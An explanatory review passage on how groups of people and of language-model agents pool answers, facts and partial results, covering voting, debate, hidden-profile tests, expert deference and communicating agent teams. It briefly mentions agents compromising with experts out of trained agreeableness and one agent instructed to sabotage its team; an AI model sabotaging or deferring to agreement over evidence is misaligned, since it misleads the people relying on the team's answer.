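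Models could make the same mistakes because they were trained on the same text, but a tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key could also cause this, and would affect people too. The figures therefore show that models do not err at random, but not that they share mistakes more often than people do.

Kim and colleagues also found that models acting as judges overrate models weaker than themselves, because they accept the mistakes that both make.

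A vote among different models often fails to beat the best of them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this does not by itself show that the group had the knowledge and lacked only a way to extract it, because 15 agents guessing at random on questions with four options would include a right answer 98.7% of the time.

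Chen tested how much the format matters by asking models the same 79 science questions with and without answer options. Every question was answered correctly by at least one model when options were given, but all the models failed on the same ten questions without them. In a larger pool, all 67 models failed on 5.2% of 330 mathematics problems, about two and a half times the rate predicted from their pairwise correlations.

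Chen also formed all 455 possible teams of three from 15 models released by mid-2026. On average, a team's majority vote scored 10 percentage points below its best member on a hard test and 2 points below on an easier mix, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. When the members were about equally good, three different models beat three samples from the best model by an average of 2.7 points. The different models' errors were less correlated (0.42) than the repeated samples' errors (0.80).

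Fortuna and Bertalanič found much the same for numerical estimates. A mixture of five similarly accurate models made errors 6.6% smaller than those of teams made up of copies of each model. But none of 4,928 mixtures did significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model.

### Two diverse agents against sixteen identical ones

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, a 2026 workshop paper by Yang, Qu and colleagues at the ICLR machine learning conference, reports a result that seems more favourable to diversity. They used three small models and tested teams of 2 to 16 agents on seven sets of questions. The agents in a team were either identical or differed in assigned persona, model, or both. Two agents that differed in both scored 67.7% by vote, while sixteen identical agents scored 65.3%.

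The figure for identical agents is an average over three teams, each built from one of the models, so the pair beat the typical uniform team but not necessarily the best one. When two agents agree, their vote is their shared answer, and when they disagree, it is a tie. If the software breaks ties at random, the pair's accuracy is exactly the average of the two members' accuracies. Unless the software broke ties in some better way, the pair's advantage must have come from the models and personas it contained rather than from voting. The pair could include only two of the three models, so it may have done better by leaving out a weak one.

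The larger teams are better evidence. Teams of identical agents that voted on answers never scored above 65.5%, whatever their size. Giving agents on one model different personas raised that peak only to 66.0%, using different models raised it to 71.5%, and using both different personas and different models raised it to 76.9%.

Yang and colleagues explain the gains with an "effective channel count", which uses the similarity of the text in a team's answers to estimate how many distinct lines of reasoning they contain. On the ARC test, giving agents different personas raised this count by 0.15 and voting accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. Using different models raised the count by 0.04 but accuracy by 2.5 points. Personas evidently made the agents sound different without changing many of their mistakes.

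### People and models as forecasters

Forecasting allows a rough comparison between human crowds and groups of models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions on 568 questions by three companies' models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and removing questions whose answers they might have seen in training made little difference. Correlations between human forecasters' errors typically range from 0.1 to 0.3, according to earlier research cited in the paper.

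By the formula for effective team size, the three models count as 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people count as 1.9 to 2.5. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1.3, while a large human crowd could count as 3.3 to 10. The size of the gap is uncertain because the human figures come from different questions, and a surprising outcome makes nearly every forecaster wrong in the same direction. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, but Kim and colleagues found that better models share more errors, which gives little reason to expect newer models to be more independent. The lower correlation among people means that another person usually adds more to a human crowd than another model adds to a group of models. The human crowd is not necessarily more accurate, though, because one excellent forecaster can beat the average of many poor ones.

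## Pooling facts and arguments through discussion

A vote uses only the members' answers. Members who talk can also exchange facts and arguments, so the group may reach an answer that nobody had at the start. How often this happens in human groups depends heavily on the task.

### Hidden profiles

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight positive, four neutral and four negative traits. B and C each had four positive, eight neutral and four negative traits. When every student read the full profiles, 83% of 18 groups chose A.

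Other groups received the same information in pieces. Each member read all four of A's negative traits but only two of the eight positive ones, and nobody else in the group had the same two. In one version, each member also read all of B's positive traits and just one of the negative ones. B therefore looked better to most members, although the group together had enough information to see that A was best. In a hidden profile, as psychologists call this kind of task, the decisive facts are split among the members, so each alone is drawn to a wrong answer. Only 18% of the 38 groups with split information chose A.

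Discussion made the mistake more common. In the version that favoured B, 61% of students preferred B before discussion and 75% afterwards. In another version, Stasser and Titus tried to provoke a useful argument by making B look best to two members and C to the other two, but these groups chose A no more often. Seven groups chose A despite the split information, and all seven had started with at least two members who preferred A.

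Stasser and Titus blame two biases in what people mention. Members tend to bring up facts that support the option they already prefer, and a fact that many members know has more chances to come up. If each member independently mentions any fact they know with probability q, a fact known to n members comes up with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, the same formula as pass@n. If q is 0.3, a fact that all four members know comes up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows.

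In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles. *Consilience* (2026), a paper about steering discussions among AI agents, summarises their findings that groups spent much more time on common than on unique information, and that they found the right answer significantly less often than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups that shared more of their unique facts made better decisions, with a correlation of 0.56.

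Discussing facts that everyone already knows may do little harm in itself. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups dwelt on what everyone knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Process gains in group decision making*, conclude that groups suffer more from pooling too little information overall than from favouring shared facts.

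### Demonstrability

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin and his colleagues found the opposite with letters-to-numbers problems, in which the letters A to J stand for the digits 0 to 9 in an unknown order. Solvers propose sums in letters, learn the result in letters, and try to work out the code in as few trials as possible. In experiments published in 2002 and 2006, groups of three or more needed fewer trials than the best of the same number of people working alone. This is strong synergy, which researchers have rarely found in human groups.

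Good ideas are easy to recognise in this task. The ten digits add up to 45, so a solver who asks for the sum of all ten letters gets back the letter for 4 followed by the letter for 5. One member has to think of this trick, but anyone who can add will see at once that it works.

Laughlin and Ellis named this property demonstrability in 1986. Demonstrability is high when the members share a system of reasoning such as arithmetic, have enough information, and know enough to follow a correct argument, and when whoever has the answer is able and willing to explain it. In the ideal case, called "truth wins," the group is right whenever at least one member is, so its success rate equals pass@n with one attempt per member. Groups can do better than this if members build on each other's partial ideas, as they can in problems with letters and numbers.

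Choosing a student president lacks most of these conditions. There is no agreed way to prove that A is best, and no member starts with the full case for A. Jarrett (2009) describes a meta-analysis of 72 studies that also found groups do better on problems with a correct answer than when they seek a shared opinion. However, the two experiments also differ in who knows what, since everyone working on a letters-to-numbers problem sees the result of every trial. A group can fail to solve a hidden profile even when it has a provably correct answer, because nobody can demonstrate the solution until members have shared the facts.

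### When every agent sees the whole question

The standard way to make language models discuss a problem is multi-agent debate, which Du and colleagues introduced. Several agents answer independently, then each reads the others' full answers and revises its own. After two or three rounds, the software takes a majority vote.

Because the procedure ends in a vote, gains from voting can be mistaken for gains from debate. Choi and colleagues tested this in 2025 on seven benchmarks, as Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) recount in *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*. Voting on the agents' first answers accounted for most of the gain that others had credited to debate. Choi and colleagues also proved that in their mathematical model, debate alone does not raise the expected number of correct answers.

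He and colleagues compared three existing methods with a majority vote of independent agents, at an equal budget. They rebuilt the methods, which were a debate, a shared message board, and a coordinator that delegates parts of the job, with agents that ran a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. On six tests, ranging from graduate-level science questions to software repair and formal proofs, all three methods scored at or below the majority vote.

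A stronger model gave the same result on GPQA, the science test. Four agents running Qwen3.8-27B scored 90.9% with a message board and 89.9% after two rounds of debate, and neither was a confirmed improvement over a single agent. The groups used about as many tokens as 4.2 independent agents, whose pass@n was 94.8%.

When every agent already has the evidence, a message mostly repeats what its reader knows. The main thing it adds is the sender's opinion, which can mislead the reader. In one chemistry problem that Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues describe, two of three models began with wrong answers, and the debate ended with all three agreeing on a wrong answer. He and colleagues found one method that beat the vote on all four tests where they tried it. They had a stronger 27B model review the 9B agents' answers and choose one.

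### When each agent holds part of the facts

A message is worth more when its reader lacks what it contains. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, turned the hidden profile into a test for agents called HiddenBench, which has 65 decisions. In one of them, four agents choose where people should go in an emergency. All four know these facts:

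- West City lies across a bridge and has hotels stocked with supplies.
- East Town lies through a tunnel and offers shelter and volunteers.
- North Hill has a school with little privacy. A driveway and walking trails lead there, but a mudslide has blocked the trails.

Each agent also has one private fact: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream will release water in a minute, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, or a massive fire is blocking the truck. The first two facts mean that the bridge is about to flood, and the last two suggest that the tunnel is blocked. North Hill is the right choice, but no single private fact is enough to show it.

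Fifteen models, mostly from 2025, chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussing such problems in groups, while a single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 67.1% in groups and 98.1% alone. Models that reasoned better alone did not reliably pool facts better. Longer discussions didn't reliably help either. On three of the tasks, GPT-4.1 agents did better with 15 rounds than with 5 or 10, but worse again with 20. Telling them to share everything they knew raised their accuracy only to 46.7%.

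Li and colleagues then changed the procedure so that every agent's facts appeared in its first message. On 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents had been able to combine the facts but had not brought them out in ordinary discussion. A lighter rule achieved much of the same gain. Each agent spent two rounds stating one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading option might be wrong, then summed up the evidence and voted. This raised accuracy to 80.0% for GPT-4.1 and 72.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

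He and colleagues ran HiddenBench with four Qwen3.8-27B agents and varied what the agents could send each other. The last column of the table below gives pass@n for independent agents with the same budget.

| What the agents exchange | Accuracy | Pass@n at equal budget |
|---|---|---|
| Messages on a shared board | 0.369 | 0.700 |
| Two rounds of debate | 0.688 | 0.703 |
| Three rounds of debate, with a hint that the facts are split | 0.841 | 0.732 |
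| Everyone's facts, with free comments | 0.881 | 0.691 |
| Bare facts only | 0.959 | 0.649 |
| Facts with comments, plus bare facts | 0.972 | 0.644 |

In the facts-only version, which He and colleagues call fact forwarding, agents use a tool that copies facts word for word, and the software rejects any line that isn't one of the task's facts. The result, 0.959, is far above pass@n.

It is also slightly above the 0.942 that an agent given every fact scored with the same budget. The difference is about one task in 65, so forwarding probably just removed the handicap of splitting the facts. The result doesn't show that four partly informed agents reason better than a fully informed one. Forwarding also used fewer tokens than the two-round debate, as many as 6.2 independent agents would use compared with 8.8 for the debate.

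### Why conclusions mislead where facts help

Suppose an agent in the emergency example knows the shared facts and that the river is just below the bridge. It can reasonably conclude that the bridge is still usable and recommend West City. But the recommendation leaves out the water level, which the agent that knows about the dam needs. If other agents also recommend West City, their agreement looks like independent support, even though they all relied on the same shared facts. A conclusion soundly reasoned from part of the evidence can still be wrong, and a reader who sees only the conclusion can't combine the evidence behind it with other evidence.

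He and colleagues saw this in their records of debates, where agents adopted each other's conclusions in place of the facts they lacked. Groups scored 0.881 when agents shared facts with comments and 0.959 when they shared only the facts. Both methods can deliver every fact to every agent, but comments also include arguments, and in one case an argument misled even an agent that had all the facts. Groups that used both methods at once scored 0.972, so comments may do little harm when agents can also read the facts separately.

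HiddenBench is close to a worst case for sharing conclusions instead of facts, because the facts that every agent starts with were chosen to point to a wrong answer. In most real work, someone who has seen part of the evidence will lean toward the right answer more often. Each agent in HiddenBench also has only a short list of facts to forward. An engineer's agent with a million lines of log files can't forward them all, and it needs some idea of the conclusion to choose which lines matter.

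### Experts and compromise

Members can also differ in how much they know about the whole question, and then the group does best to follow whoever knows most. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu and colleagues used exercises psychologists had developed for human teams. Four agents had to rank 15 items by usefulness after a crash on the Moon or a yacht fire at sea. One agent, the expert, received information from the official solution. The agents talked for four rounds and then voted.

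On the Moon exercise, the team's error was 79% larger than the expert's, and 82% larger when the experimenters told the team which agent was the expert. On the yacht fire exercise, the figures were 56% and 59%. Naming the expert helped only on a version of the student president task, where the team's error went from 99% larger than the expert's to 74% larger. Pappu and colleagues ran these exercises on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, two small models from 2024, so stronger models might behave differently.

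They also tested teams of stronger and more varied models on 100 questions from each of five standard tests. Here the expert on each question was whichever member did best on it.

| Test | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Best single member | Best member on each question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (broad knowledge) | 86.0% | 86.0% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 76.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% | 88.8% |
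| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 51.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 28.0% | 36.0% | 29.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 63.0% | 75.0% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

The paper's headline losses, 6.3% to 41.1%, compare the first and last columns of its results. They come from teams that did not know who the expert was, although the paper's conclusion says the teams knew. They also measure how far teams fell short of the best member on each question, which is a much harder standard than the best single member overall.

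Teams that knew who the expert was fell 3.7% to 24.2% short of that standard, and on four of the five tests they beat the best single member. But someone who already knew the answers had told them whom to trust on each question, which a real team wouldn't have. Without that help, the teams scored below their best single member on all five tests, though on four of them by two points or less, which is too small to mean much with 100 questions. The evidence that agents fail to use a known expert is therefore strong for the ranking exercises and weaker for the standard tests.

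Transcripts of the ranking exercises suggest that compromising with the expert hurt the teams. In one, the expert argued that a portable heater should stay low on the Moon list because the crew would be on the sunlit side and their spacesuits controlled temperature. Another agent acknowledged these points but proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. In the Moon and student president exercises, teams whose members proposed more compromises did worse relative to the expert, while those whose members deferred more did better. The correlations between compromise and the size of the shortfall were 0.55 and 0.69. The yacht exercise showed the same pattern, but too weakly to be statistically reliable.

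Averaging also explains why larger teams fell further behind their experts in the experiments. Suppose an item belongs in 13th place, and the expert puts it there but everyone else puts it fifth. The average is seventh in a team of four and sixth in a team of eight, so the expert's influence shrinks as the team grows. Averaging protects a team against sabotage for the same reason. When Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to undermine the team, the team's results were barely worse.

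Pappu and colleagues suspect that the agents compromise so readily partly because developers train them to be helpful and agreeable. They did not test this, which would require comparing such models with versions that had not gone through that training.

### Teams that learned how to discuss

Seven months later, Pappu and colleagues reported much better results from teams that had learned a procedure for working together. One team, made up of o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, practised on 15 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. After each attempt, o3-mini read the transcripts and proposed changes to the team's procedure, such as who should speak when, who should check whose work and what everyone should see. The researchers then kept the ten procedures that together worked best and froze them.

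The team runs all ten procedures on a new problem. Each produces a candidate answer and a short argument that a reader can check step by step. Then o3-mini looks for errors in the arguments and picks an answer.

Across five tests in mathematics and physics, the team averaged 66.7%, while its strongest member working alone averaged 48.8%. If each member had answered once independently and the best answer had always been chosen, the score would have been 59.0%, so the team must have given some correct answers that no member had given independently. On one competition problem, all three models first gave wrong answers. During the discussion, o3-mini supplied the key idea but miscounted, DeepSeek corrected the count and Claude checked the correction.

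The 59.0% is easier to beat than pass@n at an equal budget, because the tokens used for ten discussions per problem would have been enough for many more than three independent attempts. The result therefore doesn't show that the team reached the top level of the equal-budget ladder.

Two controls at a similar cost are more informative. When o3-mini played every role in the ten procedures by itself, it scored 58.7%, eight points below the team. Three copies of o3-mini that followed the same procedures together scored 56.0%. Since the three copies did no better than one, the team's advantage seems to have depended on combining different models.

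A second team, of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1, worked on tests of knowledge and logic. It averaged 72.8%, compared with 65.9% for its best member and 72.1% for one model playing all the roles. Choosing the best of the members' independent answers every time would have scored 79.6%. The team's discussions produced at least one correct answer for 87.9% of the problems, so on many problems the team chose a wrong answer when it had a correct one available. Some of the correct answers to multiple-choice questions would have been lucky guesses.

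To find out whether demonstrability explains such differences, Pappu and colleagues gave ten other models pairs of arguments from the teams' work, one leading to a correct answer and one to a wrong answer. They counted a test as more demonstrable the more often these judges picked the argument for the correct answer. Ranking the eight tests by demonstrability gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the teams' gains over their best members, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean identical orders). The correlation stayed between 0.86 and 0.96 when any one test was left out. But eight tests is a small sample, and because five came from one team and three from the other, differences between the teams could explain part of the pattern.

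Teams can fail even when correct answers are easy to demonstrate. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, teams that had to identify their own expert fell furthest below their best member when the subject was mathematics, where correct reasoning should be easiest to recognise. Those agents talked freely and then voted, whereas the later team had procedures for checking particular steps and a judge that compared written arguments instead of counting votes.

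### How human and machine groups compare

Human and machine groups fail on hidden profiles in similar ways. Before members reveal their private facts, both settle on the answer that the shared facts favour, even when told that members might have different information. Stasser and Titus gave this warning to all their students. When Li and colleagues gave it to GPT-4.1 agents, accuracy on three tasks reached only 36.7%.

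They also gave those three tasks to groups of people. When the facts were split among group members, discussion raised the share of correct choices from 12.5% to 38.5% for people and from 0.8% to 23.3% for GPT-4.1 agents. With all the facts from the start, people were right 60.4% of the time and the agents 73.3%. Discussion therefore closed about 54% of the gap between split and full information for people, and about 31% for the agents. The agents were better than people at reasoning from the facts but worse at drawing facts out of each other. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and the newer Qwen agents did much better in ordinary debate, but nobody has compared them with people on the same tasks.

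In their review *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney report that each extra member adds less than the last in both human and AI groups, and can even make human groups perform worse. On HiddenBench, discussion improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, but the larger groups were tested on different tasks, and on only five.

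In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information about job candidates and then a written discussion that contained every fact. The participants still hardly ever found the best candidate, because people tend to judge new information in light of what they already prefer. By contrast, GPT-4.1 and Gemini agents nearly always reached the right answer once all the facts appeared in the conversation.

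People also forget. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment that paid participants for good decisions and gave them all the same preferences, so nobody had a reason to withhold information. Most groups still chose the worse option, mainly because members misremembered facts. Others corrected mistakes about facts everyone had been given, but nobody could correct a mistake about a fact only one member had. An AI agent with its facts in its context as text can copy them exactly, and its operators can make it do so every time.

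People make better use of experts than AI agents do. Studies from 1982 to 2002, cited by Pappu and colleagues, found that human teams generally perform as well as their best member once they know who that is. The agents in the ranking exercises kept bargaining with an expert they could identify. But people also defer to rank. Torrance's Air Force crews, for example, trusted the pilot over the gunner.

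## Building on one another's partial results

On work that takes hours or days, members of a group can share partial results as well as facts and opinions. One member's half-working program or proof of a single step can become everyone's new starting point. But communicating takes time, and the group's ideas become less varied when everyone takes up the same one. Psychologists have measured both effects in people.

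### Waiting for a turn to speak

Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised brainstorming, claimed in 1957 that the average person thinks up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments that compared groups with the same number of people working alone. The experimenters removed duplicate ideas from those working alone and pooled the rest. The people working alone produced more ideas in 18 of the experiments, and there was no difference in the other four, which all used groups of two.

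Diehl and Stroebe tested three explanations for why groups produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone. The first was that group members leave the work to others. Most of the gap remained, however, when members were told that the experimenters would assess each person separately. Groups of four then produced 32 ideas, while four people working alone produced 84. The second explanation was fear of criticism, which reduced the number of ideas but could not account for much of the gap either.

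The remaining explanation was that only one person can speak at a time. Diehl and Stroebe put students in separate rooms with lights that showed when another student was talking. Some could speak only when all the lights were off.

| Condition | Ideas per four people |
|---|---|
| Talking face to face | 56 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, hearing each other | 38 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, not hearing each other | 46 |
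| Separate rooms, speaking at any time | 103 |
| Working alone in the ordinary way | 106 |

Having to wait to speak cut output by more than half, even when the students couldn't hear each other. The face-to-face groups talked for only 73% of the session, so a shortage of time doesn't explain the drop. *Production blocking and idea generation* (Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx) suggests that the delay between having an idea and voicing it disrupts the thinking that produces more ideas.

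AI agents can avoid this problem. Each can write to a shared file while the others keep working, and read the file when it needs to, although reading still uses tokens.

### How fast good solutions should spread

The loss of variety is harder to avoid. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, gave the same statistical problem to two groups of data scientists, usually with ten people each, and repeated this eight times with different problems. Members chose which variables to include in a predictive model. One trial had 14 variables, allowing 16,384 combinations. In each of 15 rounds, members could adjust their own model or copy someone else's. Members of one group saw their group's four best models, while members of the other saw only the models of four neighbours.

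After the first round, the average model was 69% better in the groups that shared with everyone than in the groups that shared slowly. But by the end, the groups that shared slowly had the better top model in all eight trials. They found the best possible model in four trials, and the other groups never found it. Members of both kinds of group chose to explore equally often, but those who saw everyone's results had quickly copied the same decent model, so they were all searching in the same area.

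*Collaborative learning in networks* reports the opposite result. In 256 online experiments with groups of 16, networks that spread information quickly did better, even on a problem that should have favoured slow ones. *What Makes Groups Successful?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, may reconcile the findings. Well-connected groups do better when members adopt the most common solution, while less connected groups do better when members copy the best performer. Brackbill and Centola's participants saw a ranked list, which encouraged them to copy the best.

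Groups can also control when they share. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, asked groups of three to find the shortest route through 25 cities over 17 rounds. Groups whose members always saw each other's routes found the shortest one in 33.3% of trials, compared with 48.3% when members looked every third round and 44.1% when they never looked. The difference between the last two figures is too small to be reliable, but groups that looked every third round had better routes on average than those that never looked. Even the leading member improved after seeing worse routes, because these contained correct stretches that the leader's route lacked.

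The advantage of occasional sharing disappeared when the software saved each person's best route for easy reloading. People then explored less, and all three kinds of group found the shortest route in about 39% of trials. AI agents that save their work in files always have this kind of storage, so they may need something else to keep them exploring.

### Copies with a shared log

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, tested teams of identical agents that shared their progress during the search. The agents had the same model, tools and instructions, with no assigned roles and no coordinator. They worked as follows:

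1. The agents race to create numbered folders, called slots. The file system lets only one agent create each folder, so each agent gets its own.
2. Each agent writes its planned approach in its slot and reads the others' plans. If an agent with a lower number has already chosen the same approach, it picks another.
3. The agents score every attempt and record the result. They add findings to a shared log, with evidence, and also record what failed.
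4. An agent keeps its own approach unless another clearly beats it on a measured and reproduced result, its own is blocked, or time is running out. Even then, it has to keep one real difference.
5. After three attempts without improvement, an agent switches to a fundamentally different approach.

The software enforces only the slots, and the other rules are instructions to the agents. News still reaches every agent at once, as in Brackbill and Centola's fast groups, but the rules are meant to stop the agents from all responding to it in the same way.

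The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple-looking video games that come without instructions. An agent must work out the controls, the rules and the goal by playing, and what it learns on one level helps with the next. Park and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, on 25 games. On each level, an agent could make up to five times as many moves as a typical human player needed. A group counted as solving a game if at least one member cleared every level, so the score for independent agents is their pass@n.

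| Agents | Communicating | Independent | Independent agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 13 |
| 5 | 8.0% | 2.2% | 33 |

In the game LP85, none of 64 agents working alone cleared every level, but teams of five did so in 65% of 20 trials. In another game, FT09, the success rate was 9.4% for one agent, 25.9% for three independent agents and 90% for a team of three.

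Teams used nearly twice as many output tokens as the same number of independent agents, so it is fairer to compare a team of five with about ten independent agents. Based on the 64 solo runs, ten agents would solve about 3.9% of the games, half the team's rate. This puts the team at level 3 of the equal-budget ladder, above pass@n with the same number of tokens. To match the teams, independent agents would have needed 3.8 times as many tokens as the team of three and 4.9 times as many as the team of five.

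Independent agents led until each agent had written about 400,000 tokens, after which the communicating agents did better. In two of the games, Park and colleagues also divided one agent's allowance of moves among five communicating agents, and this team did worse than one agent with the whole allowance. They then tried giving one agent five times the usual allowance. In one of the two games, SB26, that agent never cleared the final level, while teams of five did so in 15% of trials.

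### What the figure of 33 rests on

These gains came from very few games. Teams of five solved four of the 25 games at least once, and neither they nor groups of five independent agents ever solved the other 21. Two games, LP85 and FT09, account for nearly nine-tenths of the teams' advantage over the independent agents. Communication raised the furthest level reached on 18 games and lowered it on seven, by less than one level in each case.

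Park and colleagues calculated the figure of 33 agents from the pool of 64 solo runs, without running 33 agents side by side. The figure depends heavily on two games, each of which, according to their published rates, only one of the 64 lone agents solved. If two lone agents had solved each of those games, 21 independent agents would have matched the team of five. If none had solved one of them, it would have taken all 64. The finding that teams do better is much more secure than the number, because luck can't easily explain why most teams solved a game that all 64 lone agents failed.

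Park and colleagues chose Sonnet 4.6 partly because it was weak at these games. Their experiment therefore shows what sharing can do when a task is near the limit of a model's ability. Newer models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily on ARC-AGI-3, so a team of them could add little there.

### Packing shapes and shrinking a classifier

Two further tests were open-ended. In the first, agents wrote a program to pack polyominoes, shapes made of joined squares, into the smallest possible rectangle. The score was the share of the rectangle that the shapes filled, averaged over 70 hidden cases. Park and colleagues gave 60 Sonnet agents three hours each, either alone or in 20 teams of three. The best lone agent scored 0.883 and the best team 0.945, above the previous record of 0.894. Each team had to share two processors, the same number that each lone agent had.

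The record run shows how agents built on one another's work. Two of them tried several standard ways of placing the pieces, but the score stalled near 0.80 because these methods left gaps too enclosed for later pieces to fill. One agent then proposed placing each piece where it touches the most occupied squares. Its own version was slow and hardly raised the score. A second agent rebuilt the idea from the message in the log, without reading the first agent's code, and made it fast enough to compare every orientation of each piece. This took the score past 0.90. The third agent counted contact with the walls as well, and later refinements brought the score to 0.945. The strongest lone agent also tried maximising contact, but didn't get it to work as well in three hours.

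The gap was smaller with 72 hours. With Sonnet 4.6, the best lone agent reached 0.891 and the best team of four reached 0.910. With the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 0.893 and 0.922. Only two teams ran for each model. All the packing results compare the best runs, so they show what a team can find but are weak evidence of how a typical team does.

The other test was to make the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. Four agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol worked for 96 hours, either independently or as a team. The independent agents were ahead for about the first hour, but the team's final program was 1,957 bytes, while the best independent agent's was 3,160. The best human solution was 2,461 bytes, but this was the researchers' own compressed version of a small open-source model from 2024. It isn't clear how much smaller a program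 a determined human team could make.

The rule about keeping a difference seems to have mattered here. Within ten minutes of one agent's early success, the other three had adopted its basic design, but each went on to improve a different part. Much later, the same agent had a version of 1,993 bytes when the team's best was already 1,970. It combined a space-saving feature from its own version with a teammate's design for the final layer and got down to 1,959 bytes. The teammate then reordered some of the numbers and saved two more bytes. The team ran only once, though, so luck may account for some of its lead.

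### Why sharing each step helps

Suppose a task has two steps. One agent would need one hour for the first step and five for the second, and another would need four for the first and one for the second. Working separately, the faster agent finishes in five hours. If the first agent does the first step and the other continues from its result, they finish in two hours.

In general, let Xᵢⱼ be the time that agent i would need for step j of m. Then the finishing times are

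independent agents: the minimum over i of (Xᵢ₁ + Xᵢ₂ + … + Xᵢₘ)

sharing team: (minimum over i of Xᵢ₁) + … + (minimum over i of Xᵢₘ)

In this model, a team never takes longer than the same agents working independently, because a different agent can be fast at each step. Independent agents finish quickly only if one of them is fast at the whole sequence.

Park and colleagues also assume that an agent is equally likely to make the next discovery at any moment. If a task has ten steps that each take an agent an hour on average, one agent has a 0.8% chance of finishing within four hours, and the chance that at least one of five independent agents finishes is 4%. Five agents that share every completed step have a 99.5% chance. If they tend to follow each other, so that the five are only as effective as two, the chance falls to 28%. Sharing makes no difference when the task has only one step.

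Real teams can expect smaller gains than the model suggests. It assumes that passing on a result takes no time or effort and that the agents search independently afterwards, which copies of one AI model rarely do. Park and colleagues offer it as an illustration and do not claim to predict how long agents take.

### Progress that agents can measure

Sharing steps works only if the agents can tell which results are worth building on. In all three tests above, they could check their results as they worked, because the game showed when a level was cleared and the other tasks returned scores. An agent could therefore reject a confident teammate's bad idea and adopt a good one without needing persuasion. Without such feedback, group members have to show one another that an answer is right, and if they can't, they may compromise or follow the majority.

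Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 practical computing tasks, gives less reliable feedback. The official test runs only after the agents have finished, and the checks available before then can miss requirements. In a task to set up a mailing list, the available check covered subscribing but not delivering announcements or unsubscribing. A single Sonnet agent succeeded on 52.5% of the tasks, a communicating pair on 60.7%, and at least one of two independent agents on 62.4%. The last two results differ by only one or two tasks and come from a handful of runs, so we can conclude only that communication brought no visible advantage. The comparison also favours the independent agents, because they succeed if either of their two results passes the official test, while the pair submits only one.

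The winning digit program might fall slightly short of the required accuracy on new images. It classified 99.41% of the 10,000 test images correctly, one image more than it needed. The agents couldn't see the test images, but they could submit many versions, and some versions near the threshold will pass by luck. The independent agents could also submit repeatedly, so this casts more doubt on the record than on the comparison.

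Mathematical constructions suit this way of working because a computer can often check them. *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026) describes agents from several model families that chose their own research directions and built up a shared scientific literature without a coordinator. They obtained new results on five problems, including arrangements of 604 spheres that all touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. OpenAI also obtained a Navier–Stokes proof with about 10,000 agents. Both cases show what a community of agents can find, but measuring how much the sharing contributed would require a comparison with isolated agents.

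### Getting out of a shared dead end

*Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) found that separate runs of the same agent often stall at very different scores, and that considerable extra computation doesn't close the gaps. Each run keeps trying variations on similar solutions, which Cai and colleagues call an idea basin.

Their remedy is to split the agent into several copies at regular intervals. Each copy keeps all the files but starts with an empty conversation. After a fixed time, the software continues from the copy with the highest score. On 13 research and engineering tasks, this raised the average normalised score by 44.4% compared with taking the best of several independent runs using the same amount of computing. The schedule resembles the occasional sharing that helped Bernstein and colleagues' groups, since the copies work apart and then build on one result. Unlike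 the copies, though, people can't forget a failed line of thought while keeping all the work it produced.

In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) applied ideas from human management to the same problem in mathematics, where collaborating agents tend to settle on one line of reasoning too early. They tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems from ArXivMath, a collection of research-level questions. Independent agents solved 35% and a team of four solved 57%. An organisation that worked in phases, exploring alternative approaches and having a team check each promising answer, solved 78%.

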